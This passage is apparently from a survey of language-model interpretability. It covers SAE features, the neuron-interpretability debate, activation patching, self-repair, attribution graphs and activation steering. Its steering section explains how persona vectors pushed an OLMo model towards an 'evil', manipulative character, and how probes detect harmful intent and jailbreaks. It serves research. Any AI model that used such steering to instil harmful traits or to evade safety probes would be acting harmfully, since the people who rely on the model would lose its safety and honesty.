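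A language model usually names the features. Smith and colleagues gave a model the passages that activated a feature most strongly, passages from each lower range of strength, and random passages on which the feature was inactive. The model then described the kind of text that activates the feature. To score the description, they gave it to a second model along with new, unmarked passages and asked that model to estimate how strongly each passage would activate the feature. The score is the rank correlation between the estimated and actual strengths. Chanin examined a simpler version in which the second model predicts only whether the feature will be active.

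Averaging these scores can mislead. Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical SAE in which a small set of features does all the reconstruction and a far larger set responds only to particular pairs of words. Nearly every feature would have an accurate label, yet the labels would explain almost nothing about the activations. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend weighting each score by how often the feature is active. Even an accurate label of this kind describes only what activates a feature, so the feature's effect on later layers has to be tested separately.

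### SAEs against simpler methods

Smith and colleagues tested SAEs by using them to detect harmful intent. They expected a probe that used only a few SAE features to transfer better to new kinds of prompt than a probe on the raw activation, because the raw probe has more opportunity to fit accidental patterns. Probes on a single feature could not fit even the training data. With about 20 features, a probe fitted the training data and worked on new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse than the raw probe on the new datasets and jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

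Part of the loss occurs in the reconstruction. When the researchers trained a linear probe on x̂ instead of x, its score fell by less than 0.001 on the training data but by 0.048 on the final test, or 0.039 with the SAEs trained on chat data. The SAEs had discarded some of the information that the raw probe used. Better SAEs might succeed, or "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of features. Smith and colleagues suspect some of both, and they gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority as a result. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a related shift at Anthropic away from decomposing whole models into understandable parts, but gives the needs of current safety work as the main reason.

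*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested whether adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to a researcher's existing methods improves results, using many datasets and difficult conditions. SAE probes won on some individual datasets, but no set of methods that included them consistently beat sets of simpler methods. This is a stronger negative result than if SAE probes had only done worse on average, because a method that is worse on average can still help in particular cases.

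These tests favour probes in that they begin with a named property and labelled examples. SAEs should be most useful when nobody knows what to look for. Smith and colleagues found the flaw in their data through an SAE feature for question marks, and they doubt they would have found it with probes alone. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports similar discoveries with simple methods, such as looking up the passages in a large body of text to which a trained probe responds most strongly.

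Two 2026 papers examined whether SAEs find the features that a model uses. This is hard to check because nobody has a list of those features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore used artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of them, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71 percent of the variance. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but in one configuration on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 percent of features closely matched a feature in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29 percent did. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that any particular feature is real.

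The benchmarks researchers use to choose between SAEs have problems too. Chanin audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection. Two of them remove selected features and check whether a classifier changes in the intended way. With 500 features removed, both scores got worse as training went on, as though an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. With 50 features removed, one of the two had an average score of 0.094, and its standard deviation across random seeds on the same SAE was 23 percent of that average. The most reliable measure trains small probes on SAE features for 113 datasets, and its scores varied by about 0.2 percent.

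Label scores were also stable, varying by 0.5 percent. But they could not reliably distinguish four similar SAEs, and Chanin could not check the scores against known features because the artificial data contain no natural language. On several other measures, a different one of the four designs scored best in each of three training runs. A small improvement on one of these benchmarks may therefore be due to chance.

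### The dispute over neurons

SAEs are worth training only if the network's own neurons are hard to interpret. A neuron in a feed-forward block computes one number for each token, multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the residual stream. Researchers can therefore examine the texts on which the neuron responds most strongly and use a lens to see which tokens its fixed vector promotes. They then write a description of the neuron and test it on new text, as they do with SAE features.

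Early attempts to interpret individual neurons had discouraging results. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, an Anthropic study scored how well people could interpret each neuron in a small language model, and the median score was 0 out of 14. An OpenAI project that year found that about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

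In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to gradual growth during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". Because "do it yourself" does not contain "iy", someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things. The percentages depend on where auditors draw the line between one job and two, and on how many weak activations they include.

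Cammarata's colleagues put the claim to more exact tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of expert neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

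- A judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would respond to a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time. The comparison passages were random, which is easier than telling apart texts on similar subjects.
- They replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from the description. This undid 73 percent of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that the test could restore.
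- From the descriptions, a model wrote texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

They conclude that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions, and they accept that some neurons do have several unrelated ones.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reaches a related result by examining what neurons add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to a question about a password-cracking program and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and the neuron promotes the token "John" in both cases, so it has one function in the output even though its inputs seem unrelated. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.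 A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, which this figure does not count. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a weakness they share with SAE features.

The sharpest reply so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), points out that Goodfire's figures on weak activations come from one model and leave out a block of neurons that processes every token. With that block included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons, not 7.8 percent. The post also measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token if their loss may rise by 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest,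 but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody can read that many descriptions for each token, even if every neuron has a clear one. Explaining one particular output may take far fewer neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do.

The two sides may also be right about different parts of the network. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) predicts something like superposition in the residual stream but not among feed-forward neurons, because the residual stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If this is right, single neurons can be understandable even though the individual numbers in the residual stream are not, and SAEs that read the residual stream still have to separate a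 mixture. The evidence from Goodfire and Anthropic is about neurons, so it does not settle what happens in the residual stream.

### Information that the output does not use

An accurate reading shows that information is present in an activation, but later layers may not use it. For example, a model's final state might have three numbers, the third of which is 1 for French text and 0 for any other text. A probe can detect French perfectly from the third number, but if every token's readout vector has a 0 in the third place, changing that number has no effect on any logit. Sharkey and colleagues note that, in general, probes detect correlations, which need not correspond to variables that the model uses.

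The other instruments can also pick up information that doesn't affect the output. An SAE learns to reconstruct the whole activation, including any part that later layers don't use. A neuron's description can be correct even when its activation makes no difference. The Jacobian lens measures effects on the output, but it averages them over 1,000 other prompts, so a word can rank high in a text where it has no influence. The effect of a direction may also depend on how far the activation lies along it. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths.

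Only a small part of a concept's representation may matter for a given output. Gurnee and colleagues recorded a model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They split the result into a part made of up to 16 Jacobian-lens directions, which held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and a remainder. They then repeated the experiment in which the model thinks of an item and names it, swapping one item for another using each part in turn, at equal strength. Swapping the Jacobian-lens part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with only 5 percent for the remainder.

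The remainder can still matter for other outputs. When the model had to continue a passage in the past tense, it chose a suitable next word even though "past" never appeared in the lens. "Past" did appear when the model was asked when the events took place.

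## Testing which internal parts produce the output

Researchers can read an activation accurately without knowing whether the output depends on it. To find out, they change something inside the running model and measure the effect on the output. Usually they are looking for a *circuit*, a set of components that together produce some behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that circuits are studied because descriptions of single features leave out how features interact across layers, while a circuit makes those causal links explicit. Sharkey and colleagues treat such tests as the last step in reverse engineering a network, after breaking it into parts and describing what each part does.

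### Direct logit attribution and ablation

The cheapest starting point is direct logit attribution, which needs only one ordinary run of the model. For each component it computes

direct effect = (w_A − w_B) · c / s

Here w_A and w_B are the readout vectors of the two tokens, c is the vector that the component adds to the residual stream at the last position, and s is the number by which the model divides the final state before the readout. As in Gao and Gao's split of the preference for the correct label, the direct effects of all components add up to the logit difference, apart from a constant. Rushing and Nanda (*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, 2024) call the effect "direct" because it leaves out a component's influence through later components.

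Ablation measures both a component's direct effect on the output and its effect through later layers. The researcher replaces the component's output, lets the later layers recompute, and records how far the logit difference falls. The replacement can be a vector of zeros (zero ablation), the component's average output over many texts (mean ablation), or its output on an unrelated text (resampling). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the average to zeros, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. If a component adds the same vector to every text and later layers rely on it, zero ablation makes the component look important, while mean ablation makes it look irrelevant. Any claim that a component matters should therefore specify the replacement used. In one experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*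 (2026), the results of zero ablation and resampling disagreed completely for the same neurons.

### Activation patching

Ablation removes everything that a component contributes, including information that has nothing to do with the question. Activation patching changes only one thing at a time. To find out where a model handles the identity of a landmark, a researcher can use "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

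1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved clean value and let the later layers recompute.

Let the target be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Say it is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The share of the effect that the patch recovers is

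(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 4.5 / 6 = 75%.

Both prompts are in English, name a landmark and ask for its location. A component that handles only those shared properties has the same activation in both runs, so patching it changes nothing. The 75 percent therefore applies only to the difference between the two landmarks. The shares of several components don't have to add up to 100 percent, because if an early component passes its signal to a later one, each may recover 75 percent when patched alone.

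Patching every component separately requires one run for each, which comes to 144 runs for the attention heads of GPT-2 small. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. *Conversations* (2025) gives the formula:

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient of the target on the corrupted run

Like other gradient scores, the estimate can miss the effect of a large change. If a neuron outputs zero for every negative input, and its input is −1 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run, the estimate for that input is zero even if patching it would change the target a lot. Researchers can use the estimate to pick candidates in a large model and then actually patch those candidates.

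### Choices that change the result

The share of the effect that a patch recovers depends on the metric. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only two tokens, the logit differences in the example would give "Paris" probabilities of 0.98, 0.12 and 0.92. Measured by probability, the same patch would recover 93 percent of the effect instead of 75. If the metric were whether "Paris" was the top prediction, the patch would recover 100 percent.

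Measuring probabilities can also hide components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda studied a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier research had found two heads that lower the score of the correct name. In the corrupted runs, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so a patch could lower it by at most that much on average. Using probability, they detected only one of the two heads, but they detected both using the logit difference.

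Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, and Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most, but a patch can raise it just by damaging the model, if the damage removes the model's preference for the wrong answer. In the landmark example, this would move the logit difference from −2 to 0, an apparent recovery of 33 percent, although the patch would have restored no information about Paris. Looking at the two logits separately exposes this.

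Results also depend on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. The researcher can replace a word with a similar one or add random noise to the word's embedding, as in causal tracing, a method for locating facts. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of the middle feed-forward layers was two to five times as high with noise as with word replacement. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states unlike any that occurred in training, and they found some evidence for this in the names task. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the answer, called name movers, put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. With noise, they put 0.26 and 0.21 on the two names. Restoring a group of earlier heads then recovered only about half of the logit difference, but recovered all of it when the prompt had been corrupted by swapping names.

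The choice of which words to corrupt also affects the results. Patching missed most of the three name movers when Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", but almost every version of the method found all three when they changed "Mary" and the first "John".

What a patch can show depends on its token position and layer. If two prompts differ in one word, replacing the whole residual stream at that word in the first layer always recovers 100 percent, and so does replacing it at the last token in the final layer, so neither result is informative. The useful results come from patches between these two points, where the information moves from one position to another. Patching several layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of patching each one separately. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that patching neighbouring layers together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as adding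 up single-layer results.

#### Patching in and knocking out

The three-run procedure patches clean activations into a corrupted run and shows which ones are sufficient to restore the answer. Researchers can also do the reverse and put corrupted activations into a clean run, to find out which ones the answer needs. Heimersheim and Nanda show with two simple circuits that these tests are not mirror images:

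| How parts A and B produce the answer | Patch in A alone | Knock out A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary | No effect | Answer lost |
| Either suffices | Answer restored | No effect |

They illustrate the first row with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there turns the combination into "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, patching in the head's output doesn't restore "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Patching in the neuron's output does, so this test finds only the neuron. Knocking out parts one at a time finds the neuron, the head and both word embeddings.

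Someone who wants to control the output can patch in activations to find where a change is enough to produce an answer, and knock out parts of the model to find which one to disable to prevent that answer.

### Self-repair

Even a part that produces most of an answer can look unimportant when a researcher removes it. Suppose a head contributes 3 to a logit difference of 5. When the researcher ablates it, a backup head that had been contributing nothing adds 2.5, so the logit difference falls by only 0.5, to 4.5. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the output minus the change in the component's direct effect, which here is −0.5 − (−3) = 2.5.

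As with the two museum documents, a part's share of the credit differs from the effect of removing it alone. An explanation should credit the head with 3 of the 5 points, but removing those 3 points requires removing the backup too.

In the names task, *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing the three name movers from GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference by only 0.28 from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. *Copy Suppression* (2023) explains part of how the model compensates. The name movers' output normally reduces the backup heads' attention to the name, so without it the backups attend to the name more and copy it. Other heads normally lower the name's score, but without the name movers they attend to the name less and so lower its score less.

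Tests on the intact model alone may not be able to find a backup head, because a completely dormant backup can have the same activations, gradients and ablation effects as an irrelevant head. *Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore measures the effect of ablating each head with and without the name movers in place, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are removed. A known backup ranked above a random other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads instead did similar damage, but the figure fell to 40 percent, below chance. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing, and a head acts as a backup only for particular components.

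Self-repair is common but irregular. Rushing and Nanda ablated the heads of Pythia-1B one by one on a million tokens of ordinary text. On average, later parts of the model made up for some of the loss. The amount varied widely from token to token, even for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so a fixed correction cannot turn an ablation result into the head's true contribution.

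Perhaps 30 percent of the repair comes from the rescaling before the readout. Removing a head usually shortens the final vector, so the model divides what remains by a smaller number, and every other contribution grows. Suppose a token's logit is 15 and the ablated head supplied 0.5 of it. If the rescaling makes the remaining contributions 2 percent larger, it adds back about 0.3, so the logit falls by only about 0.2 even if no other head compensates.

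### Attribution graphs

Patching individual components shows where an output depends on the model, but leaves open which concepts those components pass to one another. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that traces such steps between features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, start by training a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict what the feed-forward blocks add to the residual stream. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that block and all later ones:

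a_l = σ(W_enc,l x_l)

ŷ_l = Σ_(k ≤ l) W_dec,(k→l) a_k

Here x_l is the residual stream at layer l, a_l is the list of feature strengths, σ is a threshold function like the one in an SAE, and ŷ_l is the predicted output of feed-forward block l. Replacing the real blocks' outputs with these predictions gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer model, a replacement model using a transcoder with 10 million features produced the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80 percent confident.

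A replacement that is wrong half of the time cannot explain an individual output, so the researchers correct it for each prompt. They add error terms that make up the difference between predicted and actual activations, and they hold the attention weights and rescaling factors at the values from the original run. The corrected model reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly. With those quantities fixed, each feature's effect on a later one is linear:

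edge from s to t = (strength of s) × (weight from s to t)

The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the output logits. If a "Texas" feature has strength 2 and connects to a "say Austin" feature with a weight of 1.5, it contributes 3 to that feature's input. A feature's incoming edges add up to its total input before the threshold.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The researchers add up influence along every path to the output, then discard the nodes and edges that carry little of it. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and causes a 20 percent drop in the share of behaviour the graph explains. They then manually group features that have similar roles.

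#### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The graph contained two routes to this answer. In one, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". The other was a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", consistent with the model having memorised a link between the two cities.

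The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing activations in Haiku itself. They inhibited groups of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal strength. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model gave answers that were not capitals.

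They also ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, took the "California" features from that run, and activated them in the original run while suppressing "Texas". The model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than the inhibition experiment, because almost any damage to a model might change its answer, but few wrong explanations would predict "Sacramento".

The tests are less demanding for the edges inside the graph. During an intervention, Ameisen and colleagues hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some effects on earlier features match the graph, so they rely mainly on changes in the model's output. They also acknowledge that they usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. In a more systematic test, they ablated features, compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph, and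 found a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after an intervention, but errors grew considerably over further layers.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from these successes. Many failures involve attention. When Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War with "B", the graph traced the answer to features on the text of option B but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year, because the method treats the attention weights as fixed and does not explain them. On a garbled request for malware, almost every node on the garbled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source.

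Later replacement models match their originals more closely on some measures. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for building these graphs, reports that for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, about 80 percent of the influence on the output traces back to input tokens rather than error terms. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted the same token as the original 98.7 percent of the time. This figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 50 percent, because Anthropic excluded the tokens that are easiest to match. A replacement that closely matches the original's outputs may also produce them by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues mention that using the model's own neurons as nodes would avoid the need for a replacement model, but neurons did worse than transcoder features in their tests.

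### When an intervention works for the wrong reason

Bhalla and colleagues treat a successful intervention as evidence that an explanation is correct. If a feature stands for "references to Paris", strengthening it should produce more references to Paris. They note that the edited activations may be unlike those the model normally computes. They expect the edits to be sound in practice because the residual stream is a sum, but this expectation can fail even in a very small example.

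Suppose a layer has two numbers, which are always (1, 0) for cats and (0, 1) for dogs. A later neuron stays at zero unless their sum exceeds 1.5, so it never responds to either animal. A researcher copies the second number from a dog run into a cat run, which makes the state (1, 1), and the neuron responds. If this changes the output, the researcher may conclude that the second number normally acts through this neuron, even though the neuron has no role in ordinary processing. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such a route a hidden pathway. The paper distinguishes between harmless departures from normal states and pernicious ones, which can support false claims about the mechanism. Anthropic's inhibition experiments raise the same concern, because they give features negative strengths that the features can never have on their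 own.

#### The subspace illusion

A related problem arises when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component. To patch along a direction v of length 1, they replace only the part of the activation that lies along v:

patched h_B = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching along a direction can appear to locate a concept in a place that the model does not use. Suppose a component holds two numbers (x, y), and only y affects the output. Its state is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B, so only x differs between them. Patching from A into B along v = (1, 1)/√2 adds (1, 1) to B's state, because the two projections onto v differ by √2. The state becomes (0, 1), and the output changes because y has risen from 0 to 1. This makes v appear to carry the information that separates the prompts,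 but copying the whole component from A gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged.

This illusion can arise in real feed-forward blocks because many directions among their neurons have no effect on what the block adds to the residual stream. In the names task, Makelov and colleagues used a standard search that trains a direction to have the largest possible effect when patched. They found a direction that seemed to encode the position of a name in a feed-forward layer that contributes almost nothing to the known circuit. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, and further tests supported its role. Subspace patching can therefore still be useful, but a direction's effect on the output is not enough evidence that the model normally uses it.

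One reply is that the component does represent the variable, but in two directions whose effects cancel. The example fits this reading equally well. Let p = (x + y)/√2 and q = (x − y)/√2, so that y = (p − q)/√2. Both p and q differ between the prompts by the same amount, so their effects on y cancel. Patching p alone changes y because q no longer offsets the change in p. Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. They doubt the one with cancelling directions because their results suggest that nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating components would contain such a pair, which they find implausible.

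The dispute matters less for explaining an ordinary output than it may seem, because on both readings the component as a whole does not affect that output. The dispute also doesn't matter for control, because patching along v changes the output on either reading. In the example, patching reliably changes the output, but this is not evidence that the model normally uses v.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

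More than one explanation of a network's behaviour may pass every test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. When they started from the algorithm instead of the circuit, more than one algorithm matched the network's internal states perfectly, and one algorithm could match several different subspaces.

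*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that large models also contain circuits that share few parts but produce the same prediction. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with a model's size that some with few parts in common must produce nearly the same final vector. If the model's top answer scores clearly higher than the alternatives, small differences between these vectors do not change the prediction. The paper proves that such circuits exist under its assumptions, but it does not establish how often researchers will find them.

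*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* measured how often more than one circuit, or group of neurons, could explain the same answer in pretrained models from three families. For each question, the researchers took the circuit that a standard analysis would report and tested every subset of its neurons. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This suggests that circuits are least trustworthy as explanations of borderline decisions.

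Small changes in the analysis can also produce a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes earlier work in which paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuits that a gradient method found, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a similar result for different sentence templates in the names task. These differences would be harmless if the circuits were different descriptions of the same computation, and some research has found that they are. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested circuits from different, equally defensible analyses and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. The paper is concerned with explanations that someone files as formal evidence, where a reader who sees only one circuit cannot tell that another reasonable analysis would have produced a different one.

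When several circuits are each sufficient for a behaviour, finding one shows a way to produce that behaviour. But as with a backup head, disabling that circuit may not control the output, because the others may still be able to produce it.

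## Changing the output by changing activations

Steering changes a model's activations while it generates text, in order to change what it writes. It usually acts on the residual stream as a whole, so a researcher can steer a model without first finding the circuit behind a behaviour. The main techniques are adding a vector to the activations, removing a direction from them, and holding an SAE feature at a fixed strength.

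### Adding, removing and clamping

To build a steering vector, a researcher runs the model on texts with and without some property, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (mean of h on texts with the property) − (mean of h on texts without it)

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Two polite replies give (3, 5) and (5, 5), with a mean of (4, 5). Two rude replies give (1, 0) and (1, 2), with a mean of (1, 1). The politeness vector is therefore v = (3, 4). During generation, the program adds a multiple of v to the activation:

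h′ = h + αv

With α = 0.5, the activation h = (2, 1) becomes (3.5, 3). A negative α pushes the model towards rudeness. The weights stay the same, and the effect ends when the program stops adding the vector.

Removing a direction takes out whatever lies along it. Dividing v by its length of 5 gives u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the new activation is

h′ = h − (u · h) u

Here u · h = 2, so (2, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6), whose component along u is zero. But texts without the property do not always average zero along u. The rude replies in the example average 1.4. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025) compares five steering methods, one of which sets the component along u to the average for texts without the property instead of to zero. In the example, that gives (1.64, 0.52).

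The third technique uses a sparse autoencoder. The researcher picks a feature f and clamps it, which means fixing its strength at a chosen value k. Passing only the edited reconstruction x̂ to the next layer would discard whatever the SAE failed to capture. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use a procedure that keeps the missing part:

e = x − x̂(z)

x′ = x̂(z with z_f = k) + e

Let x = (2, 1), and suppose only the feature with direction u is active in the SAE, at strength 1. The reconstruction is u = (0.6, 0.8), and the error e is (1.4, 0.2). Clamping the feature to 3 changes the reconstruction to (1.8, 2.4), and adding the error back gives (3.2, 2.6). This equals x + (3 − 1)u, so clamping also adds a multiple of u, but the multiple depends on how active the feature already is. If its strength had been 2.5, clamping would have added 0.5u.

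Anthropic gave the best-known demonstration of clamping in May 2024. It clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to a high value in Claude 3 Sonnet and let the public talk to the modified model for 24 hours. The model kept mentioning the bridge, and sometimes answered as if it were the bridge.

### Choosing the examples, layer, positions and strength

The examples determine what the vector contains. If all the polite texts were also longer than the rude ones, the vector would partly encode length. Early work subtracted the activations of a single pair of prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) used hundreds of varied pairs so that differences unrelated to the behaviour would mostly average out. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that vectors built from 5 to 30 random examples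 differed widely from one another, while those built from 200 to 500 were nearly identical.

The format of the examples also affects the direction, but quite different directions can control a behaviour about equally well. Braun and colleagues built vectors for the same behaviours from seven prompt formats, some with an instruction to show the behaviour and some with the answer already filled in. Vectors from different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, yet no format clearly steered better than the others.

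Researchers mostly choose the layer by trial and error. The best layer is usually in the middle or later part of the model, but it differs between models. Siu and colleagues tried several steering strengths at layers from a quarter to four-fifths of the way through each model. They rejected any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary, harmless instructions. Without this filter, steering was often more effective, but the unintended changes to other behaviour often more than doubled.

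The vector can be added at some or all token positions. The 2023 work on Llama 2 added it only at positions after the user's prompt, so the model processed the prompt without steering. Other researchers also add it at the prompt's positions. Siu and colleagues suggest that steering fewer positions may cause fewer side effects but also weaken the intended effect, though they did not test this separately.

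The strength α means little by itself, because its effect depends on the length of v and on the size of the activations. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, use a form that can be compared across models:

h′ = h + c μ v / ‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v and μ is the average length of an activation at that layer. If μ is 50 and c is 0.2, the activation moves by 10, however long v is.

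#### Steering only when necessary

Steering with a vector on every prompt also changes replies that had nothing wrong with them. In conditional steering, the program compares the prompt's activations with a reference vector and steers only if they are similar enough. Siu and colleagues found that this usually kept the effectiveness of unfiltered steering while reducing the unintended changes. It worked badly for reducing social bias because the test questions about bias resembled the ordinary prompts used to set the threshold, so the program steered when it should not have.

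*Activation capping* combines the detector and the intervention in one formula. It raises the activation's value along u to a minimum τ and does nothing if the value is already higher:

h′ = h + max(0, τ − u · h) u

The activation (2, 1) from the earlier example has a value of 2 along u, so capping with τ = 3 adds 1u. An activation with a value of 4 stays as it is. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses capping to keep models in their usual assistant role. It sets the minimum at the 25th percentile of 912,000 samples of models acting either as the assistant or as other characters, which is close to the average for assistant replies. Capping had a useful effect only when applied to several layers at once. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds set on English text do not transfer to other languages. Capping would needlessly change a normal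 reply in another language if it fell below the English minimum.

### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a largely automatic way to steer character traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the only thing the user has to supply is a description of the trait in ordinary language. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who follow the 2025 design, describe these steps:

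1. Write five instructions that encourage the trait and opposite instructions that suppress it.
2. Combine the instructions with 20 questions and generate a reply to each combination, which gives 100 replies per trait.
3. Have a judge model score each reply from 0 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence, and discard replies that fail on either.
4. Average the activations over the tokens of each remaining reply, then subtract the mean for replies without the trait from the mean for replies with it.
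5. Add the vector while the model answers 20 new, neutral questions, and measure how much the trait score rises.

The filter in step 3 is necessary because a model may fail to follow an instruction, which would put its reply in the wrong group.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied this recipe to OLMo-3-7B, an open model with saved versions available from throughout training. They steered the version that had not yet been trained as an assistant towards an "evil" character who harms and manipulates people. Without steering, the average score was 1.6 out of 100. The standard vector raised it by an average of 12.8 points over three kinds of prompt. The effect varied widely across answers. On one kind of prompt, the average rise was 11.2 points, with a standard deviation of 26.5.

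Vectors from a version of the model that had completed only 0.22 percent of its initial training could steer the finished assistant, even though their cosine similarity with vectors from the end of initial training was only about 0.3.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) built persona vectors for 53 traits in two models and used them to steer the models at strengths from 0 to 2.5. The table shows how much the average trait score, out of 100, rose at the highest strength.

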